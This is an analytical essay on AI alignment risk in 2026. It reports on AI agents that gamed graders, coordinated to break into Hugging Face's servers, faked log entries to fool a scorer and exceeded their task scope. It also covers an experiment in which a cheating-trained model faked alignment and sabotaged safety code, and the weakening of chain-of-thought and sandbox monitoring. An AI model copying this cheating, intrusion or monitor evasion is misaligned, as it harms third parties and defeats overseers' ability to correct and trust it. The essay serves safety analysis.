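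Punishing cheating works only if the grader catches enough of it. Suppose an honest failure scores 0, an unnoticed cheat scores 1, and a cheat the grader catches scores −1. A cheat with probability p of being caught then scores 1 − 2p on average. A crude cheat caught 90% of the time averages −0.8, and a subtle one caught 20% of the time averages 0.6, so training would remove the crude cheat and strengthen the subtle one. Christiano and Wiblin say that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

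When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that did most of the damage in July, it found that cheating had been rewarded. One agent was asked to recreate some software without access to the original. It obtained the original, copied it exactly and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which the website's controls did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Cheating became more common over the model's training runs, and in one run so did probing of systems outside the task. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but training can still strengthen those it hasn't observed.

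This doesn't yet explain why a model would work against people. It might cheat just out of habit, in the kinds of situation where cheating had been rewarded before. An agent with an aim is more flexible, because it finds new ways to reach the same result when the old ones fail. It can have an aim in this sense without having any feelings about it. Training on thousands of varied tasks probably favours aims, since a habit that works on one task may fail on the next. All the tasks have a score, so a model could come to pursue the score itself, or something that usually goes with it, such as passing the tests.

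Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different aims would have reason to do many of the same things. More computing power and wider access help with almost any aim. Being switched off or corrected makes an aim harder to achieve, and hiding evidence of what the agent is doing helps if people would otherwise step in. So an agent could come to resist human control without being hostile to people. But the aim has to be large enough to make resistance worthwhile, and an agent that wants only to pass today's test would gain little from controlling a government.

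Alexander Turner, the former Google DeepMind employee who spoke up in September, objected to part of this reasoning in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward is a signal that changes a model and need not become the model's goal. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and those might amount to caring about the task or to no consistent aim. This is a good objection to treating reward-seeking as inevitable, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking, especially in models that were trained on text about reinforcement learning and can infer how they are likely to be scored.

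### Three things a model might have learned

A model that scores well in training might have learned to do tasks as people intended, to complete them by any means, or to seek reward as such. These are hard to tell apart while honest work is the easiest way to a high score. The differences appear when the task is impossible or the score disappears, and no person is watching:

| What the agent learned | If the task is impossible | If the agent is sure there will be no score |
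|---|---|---|
| To do the task as intended | Reports that it is impossible | Does the task honestly |
| To complete the task by any means | Breaks rules to get the result | Still does the task and still breaks rules |
| To seek reward as such | Fakes the result or tampers with the scoring | Has no reason to do the task |

Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence for the first row. A reward seeker would behave perfectly whenever it expected a human observer to penalise cheating, so it might look like the best of the three in a careful test.

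The dangers also differ, because an agent that completes tasks by any means comes into conflict with people who get in the way, while a reward seeker comes into conflict with whoever controls the scoring, for now people at the company that built it. Christiano's phrase "misaligned goals correlated with reward" covers both. A real model may well have learned a mixture of the two and behave differently in different settings.

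### An experiment on learning to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat would make a model worse in other ways. Those colleagues included Hubinger and Benton, who both supported Coxon's warning.

The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do much worse on tests of its wider behaviour. The researchers had not trained it to deceive or sabotage, but when they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.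 When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

After ordinary safety training on chat-style questions, the model behaved well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Changing the instructions helped more. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A desire for reward can't easily explain this drop, since the model earned reward through the same cheats either way. More likely, a model that cheats against instructions comes to act like a rule-breaker in general. This route to misalignment differs from the one Christiano described and is apparently easier to block.

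The experiment shows that cheating can lead to sabotage, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a target program by using one particular weakness. This was probably impossible for many of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

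METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They mostly discussed how to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones no model had ever solved. Some agents became coordinators, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents also set up personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after some cases of mistaken identity, a way of signing messages.

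About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, running their own commands on 41 of its production machines and downloading four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the agents' goal as stealing the test solutions, and OpenAI's report says much the same, but METR found a different motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check,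 which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. METR had an AI model classify these motives and did not have time to check the results closely.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. In the transcripts it searched for this, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board before the attack joined in. They used other people's credentials, took private data and gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six that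 had considered it.

The agents did keep to some limits. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, although it carried on with other parts of the attack. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, and first asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent dropped the idea. The objection was odd, since the email would have come from a machine that the agents had broken into. METR concluded that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

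At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, which were all small, obvious tests as far as METR could tell. The agents always said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

That last finding is less certain than the rest. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They noticed that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

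METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. Agents also gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers that day, which set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack.

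### The Claude incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents and reported three on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

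BTW Media reports that in four separate runs, Opus 4.7 reached the same company and gained access to credentials and production data. It also reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and that the internal model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into an application and later stopped. Willison (2026) called the incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's. They were certainly smaller, involving six runs, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the models worked together.

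A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, but it doesn't show how often Claude would do the same if it could reach real systems more often.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in this case the model was deliberately given internet access.

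### Misconfiguration, eagerness or misaligned aims

Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by the blogger Zvi, says that Anthropic later walked this back, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that Anthropic still called the incidents a "failure of operational security" but admitted that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

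The original explanation has some merit. If a company tells a model that everything around it is simulated and asks it to break in, the model is following instructions when it does. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a similar view of both companies' incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the OpenAI breach was more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker.

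That seems right as advice to security teams. But a faulty setup explains how a model could reach real computers. It explains why the model attacked them only if the model believed they were simulated. A model skilled enough to break into a company could probably have found signs that the company was real. An accidental connection also can't explain the UK incident, because the testers provided the connection deliberately.

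The explanation fails completely for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents knew that they were attacking a real company and that nobody had authorised it. OpenAI staff did make mistakes that helped the agents. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, emphasises decisions like this one. Such decisions help explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not what the agents were trying to achieve.

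Lambert thought the agents were trying to do what OpenAI had asked and were too eager to complete their task. This fits the Claude incidents fairly well. Anthropic says it found no evidence that any of those models pursued an independent goal, and an agent that will do anything to finish an exercise could cause such incidents without one.

Over-eagerness to complete the task is a poor explanation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the agents to exploit one particular weakness and said that they would fail if they used any other approach. An agent that only wanted to complete the task would have kept looking for a way to exploit that weakness. One that took the task to be retrieving the flag by any means would have submitted the flag within hours. Many of the agents instead worked for days to make it look as if they had done the task properly. Forging that evidence did nothing to complete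 the task, so they seem to have been aiming for a passing score.

The agents' carelessness about their written reasoning supports the same conclusion. They worked hard to disguise their actions but not their reasoning, even though it described the cheating openly and a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. OpenAI tries not to use such reasoning when it trains its models. METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned in training not to worry about it, though they could also have picked up the idea from the published description of the test.

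But they didn't behave like purely selfish reward seekers either. Some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to learn something about the scorer that only other agents could use. Most of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and one with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and that behavior may have carried over to this one. The agents seem to have learned something like "get passing scores for all of us", which doesn't exactly match any row of the table.

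Better experiments could separate these explanations. A company could rerun the impossible tasks after convincing the agents that nobody would score them. Agents that were seeking scores should then stop trying, while agents that were seeking to complete the task should keep breaking rules. The company could also offer full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, an option that a reward-seeking agent should take at once. For Claude, the obvious test is to repeat the exercises with clear evidence that the targets are real. If the original attacks were honest mistakes, Claude should stop attacking.

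Anthropic ran follow-up experiments. But Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat who had sent the company questions in August, complained that its reply omitted the results and that it was withholding the logs (Casar, 2026). Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether Claude was mistaken about its surroundings or didn't care about them.

OpenAI has published one result of this kind. When it gave agents the instructions and software that it uses in its products, their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This is encouraging for customers, but it doesn't settle what the agents had learned. The drop could come from well-meaning agents following clearer instructions, or from reward seekers responding to signs that they might be penalised for breaking the rules. METR's report can't settle this either, because its agreement with OpenAI didn't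 cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

### How far this is from seeking lasting power

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that agents cover their tracks, as Christiano feared, at least from an automatic scorer. It is fairly good evidence that they seek resources, another behaviour he feared. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR had classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. There is much less evidence that agents set out to undermine human control. They got around many restrictions, but they treated these as obstacles to passing the test and hardly seem to have thought about the people who had set them.

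The agents also showed little interest in surviving. They offered to end their own runs in return for small clues about the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working, and waited or told the others.

Even so, a project can outlast the agents that began it. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The agents of 19 July continued earlier agents' work, though they had not taken part in the original attack.

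Christiano and Wiblin say the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The two main differences they name are that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Both differences are very large, but the first is less remote, because the agents already treated the scorer as something to deceive. If they had expected a person to read their transcripts and fail them, they would have had the same reason to deceive that person, and it isn't obvious that they would have held back.

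An agent with a few days to pass a test seems a long way from full ambition, because it gains nothing from controlling anything after the test. The Claude models were even further from it, if Anthropic is right that they had no goal beyond the exercise.

The gap might narrow as companies give agents longer jobs. OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work on ExploitGym, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. An agent that ran a business for a year, and cared about its results as these agents cared about their scores, would have reason to keep its money and access and avoid being switched off until the year ended. Nobody has shown that aims learned on tasks lasting hours or days would carry over to a job that long. The agents' refusal to trick a researcher by email is a small sign that some of their restraint might carry over too.

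## What it means that alignment is not on track

An agent that cheats to pass a test is a manageable problem if its developer can find out what it has learned and correct it before building a much stronger system. In September, Hubinger, Pachocki and Christiano all doubted that developers were ready to do this. They made three separate claims, each of which would take different evidence to refute, but news coverage tended to merge them into a single admission that nobody knows how to control AI.

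### Three claims

Hubinger's claim was only about Anthropic, which he said had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The company has plenty of research projects, so he must have meant something more by a plan, presumably a series of steps that, if each worked, would leave the company with a superintelligence that did what people intended, and a way to tell whether each step had worked. Anthropic could prove him wrong by publishing a plan that outside experts found credible.

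Whether alignment is on track depends on how soon superintelligence arrives as well as on how the research is going. If alignment needs five more years of research, it is on track if superintelligence is ten years away but badly behind if superintelligence is two years away, even if the research is going well. The faster self-improvement that worried Hubinger would leave less time. His "not clearly" leaves room for doubt, as does the wording used by the founders of Sequent, a nonprofit that former members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team helped to start. Clark, in *Import AI 461*, quotes them as writing that it is "unclear whether alignment is on track" to be ready in time.

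Pachocki claimed that no lab, including his own, could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". This allows full speed for a while and slower scaling afterwards. He would be wrong if a lab had good evidence that its methods would keep working for the next few generations of models at the current pace. The claim is hard to refute because "much longer" could mean three months or two years.

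Christiano made the broadest claim, that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Even if Anthropic found a plan and OpenAI slowed down, he could still be right, because a third company might build superintelligence carelessly. But an agreement to delay superintelligence could prove him wrong without any progress in alignment.

### What "acceptable" could mean

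Christiano didn't say what level of risk he would accept, but other industries have had to choose one. British safety regulators, using limits worked out with nuclear power stations in mind, treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year. If only one in ten such losses killed everyone, each person's risk of death would be 1 in 250, which is 40 times the upper limit and 4,000 times the lower one.

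A 4% risk is similar to what another nuclear standard permits, but that standard covers a much less severe outcome. A common target for existing reactors is no more than one core-damaging accident in every 10,000 years of operation. The world has just over 400 reactors, so if they all only just met the target, the chance of such an accident somewhere would be about 4% a year. A country can recover from a meltdown, and most people living nearby survive it. Aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse outcomes. They tolerate minor faults fairly often, but expect a failure that would destroy an airliner less than once in a billion flight hours. By that reasoning, the limit for a permanent, worldwide catastrophe should be far stricter than the limit for a meltdown.

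Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Stuart Russell, a professor and prominent AI researcher, as saying that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. If the risk started at 10%, a millionfold reduction would leave a risk of 1 in 10 million.

Someone could reasonably choose a looser standard, because AI might also cure diseases, and a person dying of one might gladly accept a 4% risk. But most of the people AI puts at risk have had no say, unlike airline passengers, who choose to fly. The benefits would therefore have to justify imposing the risk on everyone. Christiano's claim doesn't depend much on the choice of standard. If he is right that the risk is 15% over three years, it is too high by almost any standard, so a critic would do better to dispute the estimate.

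### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki gave the fullest explanation of why alignment is hard. He divided alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes working out what people want and knowing whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Value alignment is the system's ability to hold general principles and apply them sensibly when its objectives are unclear, the situation is unfamiliar, or someone is trying to trick it.

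Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent to cut the electricity bill. A goal-aligned agent understands what the manager wants, so it will look for lights left on overnight and won't switch off the freezers. But it might discover that it could secretly draw power from the building next door. This would cut the bill, and the manager never mentioned it, so the agent needs something like values to rule it out.

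Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, since an agent that really cares about a goal has to infer the values behind it. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, because a superintelligence would presumably spend much of its time in situations nobody had thought to give it instructions for.

Developers use two main kinds of methods to train models to be aligned. In the first, they write down how the model should behave, in a document often called a spec or a constitution. During reinforcement learning, another AI system usually judges the model's actions against this document, and the model gets a higher reward for complying. This works well on average and is a core part of how companies make AI assistants, but it can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. Pachocki's example is the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating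 people but still broke into computers, apparently because they had learned the rule without the principle behind it.

The second family relies on what the model learned in pretraining. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can imitate many characters, including honest and considerate ones. Developers can train it further on material that brings out such a character. If this works, the model may act honestly in situations it wasn't trained for, because the character would.

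Pachocki thinks that if developers then train the model hard to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, in which it adjusts its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, presumably one of Anthropic's.

OpenAI uses both families of methods and mixtures of them, and each should make up for some of the other's gaps. A good character could guide the model in situations the scoring didn't cover. But the training on hard objectives that makes models more capable also weakens their character, and more capable models encounter stranger situations, which the scoring is least likely to have covered. So both methods may become less effective as models improve.

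### Why passing tests is not enough

Pachocki calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". A model has to apply what it learned in training to new situations, and researchers have no satisfactory theory of when it will.

Testing gives only limited assurance that a model will behave well. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen tests. A standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 300 times a day. The rule also assumes that the tasks resemble the tests, but Pachocki is worried about situations that don't. For example, a developer cannot safely set up anything close to a situation in which an agent has just gained control of a data centre and believes nobody is watching.

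The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem. Roughly, an AI system has to reject a catastrophic option the first time it really has one. Developers can rehearse with fake options, but a capable model may notice that they are fake. OpenAI acknowledged in December that more capable models recognise signs that a test is artificial and may adjust their behaviour. It also reported a case where this made models look worse than they were. Models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

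Sequent's founders describe the big labs' methods as "essentially reactive", meaning that the methods work but give no principled way to predict when they will stop working. The nonprofit wants to use fields such as learning theory and game theory to find reasons to trust a model before it encounters a new situation. That would provide much of the sort of plan Hubinger says Anthropic lacks, though Sequent's research had hardly begun.

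*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a more pessimistic view, in which training leaves a model with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards. These drives would look harmless in training but lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system. Pachocki's title, "An Alien Mind", suggests some sympathy with this view, and he warns against assuming that AI generalises in a human way. But the Hugging Face agents don't support it very well, because cheating on a test and then trying to fool the examiner is fairly human behaviour.

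### Reading what a model writes to itself

Without a theory of generalisation, developers have to watch what their models do. Pachocki thinks being able to check alignment is for now arguably more important than the alignment methods. OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The idea depends on developers not rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself during training. A model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, but if developers also penalised bad intentions there, it might just learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers because it feared that showing the reasoning would create pressure to make it presentable.

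*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) already called this method a "new and fragile opportunity". Hubinger, Benton and Irving, who all spoke up in September 2026, co-wrote the paper. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons.

Agents now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other agents. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of supervision.

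Models have also become much better at controlling what they write. Earlier in 2026 they were very bad at it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an experiment in which researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. At that time, OpenAI could still describe models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

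By September this had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter medium-length reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed this 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being read, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, and in some successful simulated attacks it wrote none.

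Pachocki's remaining reason is that models have become better at reasoning without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute measured this for its December findings, using mathematics problems that a model had to solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, reports that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could get past problems of about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would miss any planning a model does without writing it down, and 40 minutes of a good student's thinking is enough for a fair amount of planning.

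*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), a November study at OpenAI, found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Monitoring is therefore likely to get harder, because companies are unlikely to stop improving pretraining. The Russian business site Инк reports that the study also attributed the problem to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

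Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each piece of written reasoning. The change has been controversial, and Pachocki's essay doesn't mention it. If it contributed to the decline, part of the decline resulted from a decision that OpenAI could in principle reverse, though its models would lose some capability.

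UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers monitors that see only a model's actions. In one experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The 45% overstates how often Mythos escaped unnoticed, because it leaves out the runs in which Mythos refused to try. Mythos refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The institute also tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The 45% is still better evidence about whether the monitor would stop a model that was willing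 to escape, since the refusals are evidence about the model's willingness.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute was already expecting some decline because it had interviewed 25 experts in May for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

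Monitoring is still useful, because models struggle to keep something out of their reasoning when that reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested what models can do under explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Pachocki hopes to supplement written reasoning with monitors that read the activity inside the network. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that there is "currently no promising backup plan". The UK institute takes a position between the two and thinks other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning.

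### How the present risk can be low

Anthropic rated the present risk as low in August, and Hubinger agreed. That rating is consistent with having no plan. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to have bad aims, be able to carry them out, and get past the safeguards. If, purely for illustration, a model has a 20% chance of having dangerous aims, a 1% chance of being capable enough to act on them, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries, the risk is 0.1%. If only the chance that it is capable enough changes, rising to 90%, the risk becomes 9%, although alignment is no worse.

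It therefore matters why the present risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic also judged it "very unlikely" that it had failed to find severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment did exist, the company thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists the possibility of capabilities and tendencies changing suddenly with scale.

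Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic omitted from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

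The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. But if the review is right, the "low" rating rests on limited capabilities, so it can't hold for a much stronger model, as a rating based on good alignment could.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic still rated misalignment risk as low in November, when the model was Mythos 5.2, and tentatively agrees. Mythos 5.2 was very good at escaping weak sandboxes, so the safety margin was presumably smaller than in July.

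### The case for optimism

Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had some evidence for this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as Sol. Later versions also seem to cheat very little. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking if they try. They also show that a claim about "the industry" may not apply to its best company.

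Other results for Astra were worse. In the UK institute's simulated hacking tasks, it completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the institute told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol on ordinary work but more dangerous when a task gives it a reason to go beyond its scope. It is also harder to monitor, so it is harder to be sure that it behaves better on ordinary work.

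Some researchers had become much more optimistic before the summer. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought existing approaches would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work.

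One of Garriga-Alonso's two main arguments is that models now absorb an understanding of human values from human writing, whereas researchers used to worry that they could never explain those values to a machine. He is right about that, and it removes what looked like a very hard problem in 2019. But getting models to act on that understanding has turned out to be harder. The Hugging Face agents often understood that their attack was out of scope and carried on.

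The other argument is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth, new models are expensive, and no single model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment science at Anthropic when Transformer interviewed him, also thought that safeguards could improve step by step with the models.

I think this is the optimists' best argument, and the summer's events partly support it, because agents broke out, people stopped them, and both companies changed their practices. But it depends on capabilities continuing to grow gradually. An intelligence explosion of the kind Christiano fears might leave time for only one or two rounds of learning between models that can't take over and models that can. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely has good reason to side with Garriga-Alonso, and much of the disagreement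 about alignment is really about how likely an explosion is.

Even the people who reported progress were cautious about superhuman models. Leike said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode". Greenblatt had found that methods for supervising strong models with weaker ones worked better than he expected, but he thought "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He has also written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the risk from misalignment to 7%. That would be a large improvement, but both his 7% and Dalrymple's 5–8% are far above the level of risk considered acceptable for a nuclear power station.

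### Having AI do the alignment research

The closest the labs have to a plan is having AI systems do alignment research. OpenAI wants its planned automated researcher to work on alignment. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. Reasoning models, for example, made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. In Anthropic's April experiment, Claude agents made far more progress on one open safety problem than two human researchers did.

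One objection to having AI models do alignment research is that it relies on the systems it is supposed to check. A model that has learned to aim for high scores may produce research that looks good to whoever scores it. A model with worse aims could deliberately do subtly bad work so that its successors share those aims. Anthropic includes a threat of this kind in its risk report, "diffuse sandbagging", which is roughly deliberate underperformance spread across many tasks.

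Supporters reply that nobody has to trust a superintelligence at the start. Developers could take models too weak to deceive them successfully, use them to align slightly stronger ones, and repeat the process, with people checking each stage. Checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. METR's review is some support for this, because people can use models with limited capabilities fairly safely even if their alignment is doubtful.

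The reply works better for research whose results people can score. In Anthropic's experiment, people had written the scoring rules, so they could tell how well the agents had done. Nobody has a scoring rule for whether a new training method will keep a superintelligence honest when it is sure no one is watching. The UK institute's findings also suggest that checking is getting harder.

Automation also has to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up everything else to put alignment on track, and the people checking the work have to keep up. Suppose alignment needs five years of work at today's pace and superintelligence is three years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence will arrive in less than four months, but alignment will still take six. Pachocki says OpenAI has held back from making its models better at mathematics research because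 it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. He doesn't say how the company divides its effort between those two.

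## What "meaningful risk" in "the very near term" amounts to

Christiano quantified the "meaningful risk" in a footnote to his September warning, but most of the coverage left the numbers out. He put the "all-things-considered risk" at 4% for the coming year and 15% for the coming three years together, so "the very near term" presumably ended no later than September 2029.

Christiano said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thought the problem was. He did not claim to have a model behind them. AI safety researchers usually call an estimate "all-things-considered" when it accounts for everything they know, including that sensible people disagree with them and that companies or governments may slow down. Christiano's argument alone might have led him to a higher number.

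A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, because the chance of getting through all three would be 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88.5%. Christiano's 15% is higher, so he seems to have expected the risk to rise. If the risk was 4% in the first year and the rest was spread evenly over the next two, it would be about 5.9% in each of those years, provided people had kept control until then (0.96 × 0.941 × 0.941 ≈ 0.85).

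This arithmetic relies heavily on two round numbers. Someone who says 15% may mean anything from 12% to 18%, and a steady risk slightly above 4% would fit the bottom of that range. But Christiano said in November that much of the risk was "further out", so the rise is probably real.

### Figures that measure different things

The other well-known figures from 2026 cover different events and periods:

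| Who | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
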